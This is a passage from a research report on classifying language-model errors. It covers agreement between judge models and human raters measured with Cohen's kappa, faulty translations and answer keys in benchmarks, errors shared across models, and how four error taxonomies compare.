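Invented facts and sources appear throughout the records of real use, but false presuppositions are hard to identify there. A report that a chatbot described a nonexistent policy often omits the exact question, so readers can't tell whether the user had assumed the policy existed. Li and colleagues define hallucination as presenting false, misleading or inaccurate claims as facts. This definition would cover answers that accept a false presupposition, as well as repeated misconceptions and confidently stated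 miscounts.

Popularity bias is also hard to detect in systems in use. The answers about the pope and voter registration in Nevada are consistent with it, but the audits classify them as outdated. Ordinary users rarely ask the pairs of nearly identical questions that would isolate the bias.

Counting errors and paradoxes hardly appear. Neither has its own category among the 14 failure modes from incidents, the 38 from news answers or Vinay's 15. Only two of the 499 incidents involved a failure of commonsense reasoning, the category that would fit them best.

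Errors about paradoxes probably go unreported because few people ask about paradoxes outside philosophy and logic. But people often ask for things that require counting, such as a summary of a certain length or the number of items that meet some condition. A wrong count rarely makes the news, and questions about popes and polling places would not reveal one. The lack of reported counting errors is therefore weak evidence that models count reliably in everyday use.

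## Do the categories hold up? Agreement between raters and between taxonomies

If an error category describes something real, two people who sort the same failures separately should mostly put the same ones in it. Researchers can measure how often the two people agree, and can also compare taxonomies by different authors to see whether they divide up errors in similar ways.

### Cohen's kappa

The percentage of cases on which two raters agree can be misleading because some agreement happens by chance. If two raters each apply a label at random to 5% of cases, they will agree about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05²), mostly because neither applied it. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

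κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is what chance would produce.

In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, by Madhu Sudhan Rao Beesetty, a judge model and human readers decided whether each of 142 wrong answers showed "Compositional Collapse". In this error, a model notices a necessary part of a problem but later drops or misuses it.

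| | Readers applied the label | Readers withheld it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge applied the label | 38 | 56 | 94 |
| Judge withheld it | 14 | 34 | 48 |
| Total | 52 | 90 | 142 |

The judge and the readers both applied the label to 38 answers and both withheld it from 34, so they agreed on 72 answers, or 50.7%. The judge applied the label to 66.2% of the answers and the readers to 36.6%. If their decisions were unrelated, both would apply it 24.2% of the time (0.662 × 0.366) and both would withhold it 21.4% of the time (0.338 × 0.634), so they would agree 45.7% of the time by chance.

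κ = (0.5070 − 0.4567) / (1 − 0.4567) = 0.093

The judge and the readers therefore agreed barely more often than they would by chance. But they agreed 97.8% of the time on whether an answer was correct (κ = 0.932).

### How the order of the tests changed the result

Beesetty originally wanted to find out how common Compositional Collapse was. Twelve models gave 2,316 usable answers to math word problems in 11 languages, and 1,546 were wrong. The judge, Claude Sonnet 5, quoted any evidence it found of Collapse, of Reasoning Drift (a good start followed by an error that spreads) or of a broken output format. A program then checked for each kind of evidence in a fixed order and labeled each failure by the first match. It checked for Collapse first, and Collapse was the most common label for all 12 models.

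Of the failures, 50.1% had evidence of more than one category, almost always Collapse and Drift. This overlap is expected, since a model that identifies a detail early and drops it later has also started well and then made an error. When the program checked for Drift first, Drift became the most common category for 11 of the 12 models.

Across the six possible orders, Collapse's share of the failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% and Drift's from 14.9% to 64.7%. The highest figure for Collapse includes every failure with any evidence of it, and the lowest includes only failures with no evidence of Drift or a broken format. Both figures come from the same judgments, so a reader who sees only one could easily misjudge how common the error is.

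### The same judge with different instructions

The low kappa could mean that the category was too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or that the judge model applied it in an unusual way. To find out, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the 142 answers without seeing the earlier labels. These readers marked 21 answers as unclear, which left 121 for comparison. Beesetty then gave the judge the same instructions as the human readers and had it label the answers again.

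| Raters | Answers compared | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| First and second readers | 121 | 0.659 |
| First readers and original judge | 121 | 0.074 |
| Second readers and original judge | 121 | 0.094 |
| First readers and judge with human instructions | 106 | 0.537 |
| Second readers and judge with human instructions | 106 | 0.636 |
| Judge with original and human instructions | 106 | 0.197 |

When the model used the human readers' instructions, its labels agreed with the second readers' labels almost as well as the two groups of readers agreed with each other. Its new labels agreed much less well with those it had produced earlier from the original prompt. The main problem was therefore the original prompt, not the model or the category.

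Unlike the human instructions, the original prompt had the judge count details that the tested model had invented as well as those it had noticed, and look for evidence of every failure mode. It also emphasized the reference answer and gave no example. Beesetty changed all of these at once, so the experiment does not show which changes mattered.

The readers' agreement may also depend on their instructions. Both groups saw the same clear-cut example of Collapse and may have looked only for errors that resembled it. The kappa also depends somewhat on how the unclear answers are counted. Counting them all as Collapse would lower it from 0.659 to 0.467, while counting none of them as Collapse would barely change it.

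### When the question is wrong

The original judge applied the label 1.81 times as often as the first readers. Much of the difference came from one round of the test, which had only two problems. In that round the ratio was 4.18, and in the rest of the sample it was 1.17.

The English version of these problems says that a man's dogs each have "13 puppies with spots". The reference answer counts all 702 puppies as spotted, which gives 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations leave out "with spots", so a model that reads them correctly gets 99 out of 900, or 11%. All 12 models scored zero on this round in Bengali and Chinese.

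The sample included 32 answers to these faulty translations. The judge labeled 27 of them Collapse, while the first readers gave that label to 4 and the second readers to 8. In effect, the judge marked the models wrong for dropping a detail they had never received. One of the second readers noticed the problem without being told and wrote that the question didn't mention spots.

Beesetty found other faults by comparing the numbers in different translations. In the English version of one problem, eight apartments are vacant in each of five complexes, but in the Chinese version all the apartments are vacant, which changes the answer from 40 to 500. This check cannot detect a missing phrase such as "with spots", because all the numbers are still there.

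The faulty translations do not explain most of the disagreement about individual answers. The kappa between the original judge and the first readers was still only 0.180 after excluding the two-problem round.

### Four checks and their limits

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares the rate of a failure mode across models:

1. Change the order in which the program tests the categories.
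2. Report how many failures fit more than one category.
3. Have people label a sample that includes the hard cases.
4. If one rater applies a label much more often than another, look at the questions responsible.

The third check matters because an easy sample can hide a problem. When Beesetty had results from only the six languages in which the models did best, the judge and the readers applied the label at similar rates, 62.1% and 58.6%.

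The study is narrow. Its 22 problems have only eight different structures, all of them school-level math, and it examines one category, which Beesetty invented. The models are a convenience sample, and one of them is also the judge. Each language had one reader per round, so a reader's unusual strictness could be mistaken for a difference between languages. Beesetty was also the first reader for Telugu.

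Comparisons between models may be valid despite the low kappa, because two raters can disagree about which answers show Collapse and still rank the models in the same order. Testing whether they do would require many more labels for each model.

### Why other studies report higher agreement

Some studies report much higher agreement. Cemri and colleagues developed their taxonomy of failures in multi-agent systems with the help of expert annotators, whose kappa was 0.88 according to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026). Cheng and colleagues had two models label failed Cangjie programs, and the models agreed about 99% of the time. Most of those failures fell into one category, which raises the agreement expected by chance, but even if that was as high as 72%, kappa would be about 0.96.

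Other results are closer to Beesetty's. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) had four experts label failures by groups of agents. One question was roughly whether the agents had a sound basis for what they told one another. The experts' agreement on it was only 0.398 on Fleiss' kappa, a similar measure for more than two raters. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that judge models disagreed about the detailed causes of failures even when given the same definitions and answers.

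The type of judgment probably explains much of the difference. The models that labeled the Cangjie programs could see error messages, whereas deciding whether a model noticed something and then dropped it requires interpretation. Judges also tend to agree on whether an answer is correct. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026), five judge models that graded answers to science questions had kappas of 0.73 to 0.92.

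Raters who have worked on the definitions may also agree more often because they share an understanding that the written version leaves out. A high kappa among them does not guarantee that a newcomer, or a model given only the written definitions, would apply the categories the same way.

### Wrong answer keys

The missing spots are an example of a wider problem. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists audit six physics benchmarks. For three that draw on public sources, the physicists reviewed 152 cases in which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Only four were real errors by the model. The rest were due to faulty questions, wrong reference answers or graders that rejected correct answers. One grader gave no credit for P/(3√6), although it equals the reference answer, √6P/18. A taxonomy built from those 152 cases would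 have shown very little about how the model fails.

After corrections, GPT-5.6-Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. This comparison needs care, because the corrected version kept only 116 of the 202 questions and the physicists had reviewed only questions that the model consistently missed. Removing 86 such questions would alone raise its score to about 82%. Removing faulty questions is right, but the audit would not have found any on which the model happened to match a wrong answer key.

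Correcting questions and reference answers can also change how methods rank, as it did in an audit of questions about databases that *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites.

Checking every question by hand takes a lot of work, so some researchers use models to find the suspicious ones. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) uses results from 114 models on seven benchmarks to find questions on which stronger models do worse, which often means the answer key is wrong. Of the questions it flagged, 81% were mislabeled or subjective, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95% were. The paper also warns that new benchmarks often copy questions from older ones, including their mistakes.

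A real failure mode can produce the same pattern, as it did in the winning tasks of the Inverse Scaling Prize. An automatic filter might remove the questions that reveal such an error, so people still have to check what it flags.

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) combines the two approaches for a test in which models choose the right dictionary meaning of a word. Models flagged suspicious labels, and experts decided whether to change them. On the 211 items whose labels changed, GPT-5.5 gained 190 correct answers and lost 5. Some gain was likely, because the experts mostly reviewed labels that models had flagged, although the experts made the final decisions.

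### Errors that different models share

If models from several developers make the same error, it is less likely to be a quirk of one model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies.

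Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Two people who both got a question wrong would probably also pick the same wrong option more than a third of the time.

Chen found that all 67 models tested failed on the same 17 of 330 math problems, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on how often each pair of models failed together predicted only 2.3%. The number of problems is small, but the result suggests that some problems are difficult for all the models in a way that pairwise comparisons don't reveal.

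Wrong answer keys could explain part of both results. If the key is wrong, the models that solve the problem correctly will all be marked wrong for the same answer. This would happen more often to more accurate models, so they would appear to share more errors.

Shared errors are also a problem for researchers who use one model to check another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, calculate how often two models will accept the same false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the probability that both accept one is

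p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both will accept 4% of false claims. That share rises to 8.2% if their errors have a correlation of 0.26, and to 9.8% if the correlation is 0.36. Halving each model's error rate to 10% would help much more than lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, because both models would then accept only about 4% of false claims even with a correlation of 0.36.

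Gorbett and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained simple classifiers to judge claims from models' internal activations. For one type of classifier, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. For another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

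Agreement between two judge models is weak evidence that their labels are right. In Beesetty's study, when DeepSeek-V4-Pro used the original prompt, its kappa was 0.333 with the original judge but no more than 0.09 with either group of readers.

### Where four taxonomies put the same errors

Different authors may also disagree about which categories to use. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), sorts the failures reported in earlier research in two ways. It groups them by the kind of reasoning involved: informal, formal or embodied (reasoning about the physical world). It also separates fundamental failures, which it attributes to the design and training of models, from limitations in particular applications and from robustness problems, where a small change to a question changes the answer.

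The table shows where the four categories in this report would go in each taxonomy. Where a taxonomy has no matching category, the table lists the closest one.

| Error | Borji's archive | Inverse Scaling Prize | ErrorAtlas | Song and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False presuppositions | Factual errors (an essay on an invented blue wolf) | No task | No category; closest is factual error | Covered only as faulty math problems |
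| Popularity bias | Logic (a fake Monty Hall problem) | Strong prior (Memo Trap) | No category; closest is logical reasoning error | Cognitive biases, or failure to suppress a learned response |
| Counting | No category; closest is math or spelling | No task | Counting or enumeration error | Arithmetic and mathematics, as a fundamental failure |
| Paradoxes | No category; closest is logic | No task | No category; closest is logical reasoning error | No category; closest is logic in natural languages |

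The taxonomies differ partly because they sort errors on different bases. Borji mostly sorts failures by task or subject. The categories in the Inverse Scaling Prize are suspected causes, while most of those in ErrorAtlas are symptoms, such as a missing element or a wrong calculation. Song and colleagues sort by both the kind of task and how deep they judge the problem to be.

If a model answers an altered riddle with the original's famous answer, Borji might file the error under logic, McKenzie and colleagues under a strong prior, and Ashury-Tahan and colleagues under logical reasoning errors. These labels are compatible because the first describes the question, the second a possible cause, and the third what went wrong in the answer.

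An error can fit several categories even within a single taxonomy. Borji asked ChatGPT where the "o" is in "strengths", and it replied that the letter was between the "e" and the "n". Borji filed this under spelling and grammar, but the question also contains a false presupposition, because the word has no "o".

The gaps in the table partly reflect what each project was looking for. An error that larger models made less often could not win the Inverse Scaling Prize, even if it was still common. The survey by Song and colleagues is about reasoning, so invented names are largely outside its scope.

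Recording the task, the symptom and the suspected cause separately would avoid many of these conflicts. The cause could stay blank until an experiment supported one. Song and colleagues call counting errors a fundamental failure and cite research that offers three explanations, each of which needs its own evidence: tokens, the way models represent positions, and training data.

The table compares only the names and definitions of categories. A stricter test would apply two taxonomies to the same failures.

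*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* measures how quickly known categories turn up in a sample. Fifty failed traces were enough to find examples of all its broad categories, but only about 81% of its 26 detailed labels. Finding 99% of the labels took 2,000 traces. This suggests that small samples can reveal the common types of failure, but not that another team would have divided them into the same categories.

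### Why imperfect categories can still be useful

Song and colleagues argue that researchers need categories to notice patterns across otherwise separate studies. They compare this to incident analysis in safety-critical industries. Categories can help this way even if their boundaries are unclear.

A label that is often wrong can still reveal a real change. Suppose a judge flags 80% of the answers that contain a certain error and 20% of those that don't. If training reduces the true error rate from 50% to 30%, the measured rate will fall from 50% to 38%. The measured drop is in the right direction, but it is 12 percentage points instead of 20.

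Comparing error rates before and after training works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rate both times. Suppose two models both have a true error rate of 30%, and the judge catches 80% of each model's errors. If it also wrongly flags 20% of the first model's error-free answers and 40% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes in a less familiar style, the measured rates will be 38% and 52%. The second model will look much worse, although both make errors equally often.

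*Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses the taxonomy from Cemri and colleagues to compare agents before and after training. Coordination failures fell from 67.8% to 62.0% of conversations, and failures to check the work or stop at the right time fell from 58.8% to 53.5%. Specification problems stayed at about 88%. The same judge and prompt labeled both sets of conversations, so the changes are more believable than the rates. Human labels for a sample from each set would show whether training also changed the judge's error rate.

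Raters can agree closely on a category that is of little use. Two raters could agree perfectly on which wrong answers are longer than 200 words, and a developer might learn nothing from it. A category is more useful if it predicts how a model will do on new questions. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro made fewer computation errors than Gemini 1.5 Flash, and suggested that Pro might be worth its higher price for work that involves calculation. A buyer can test this by giving both models new calculations from the buyer's own work.
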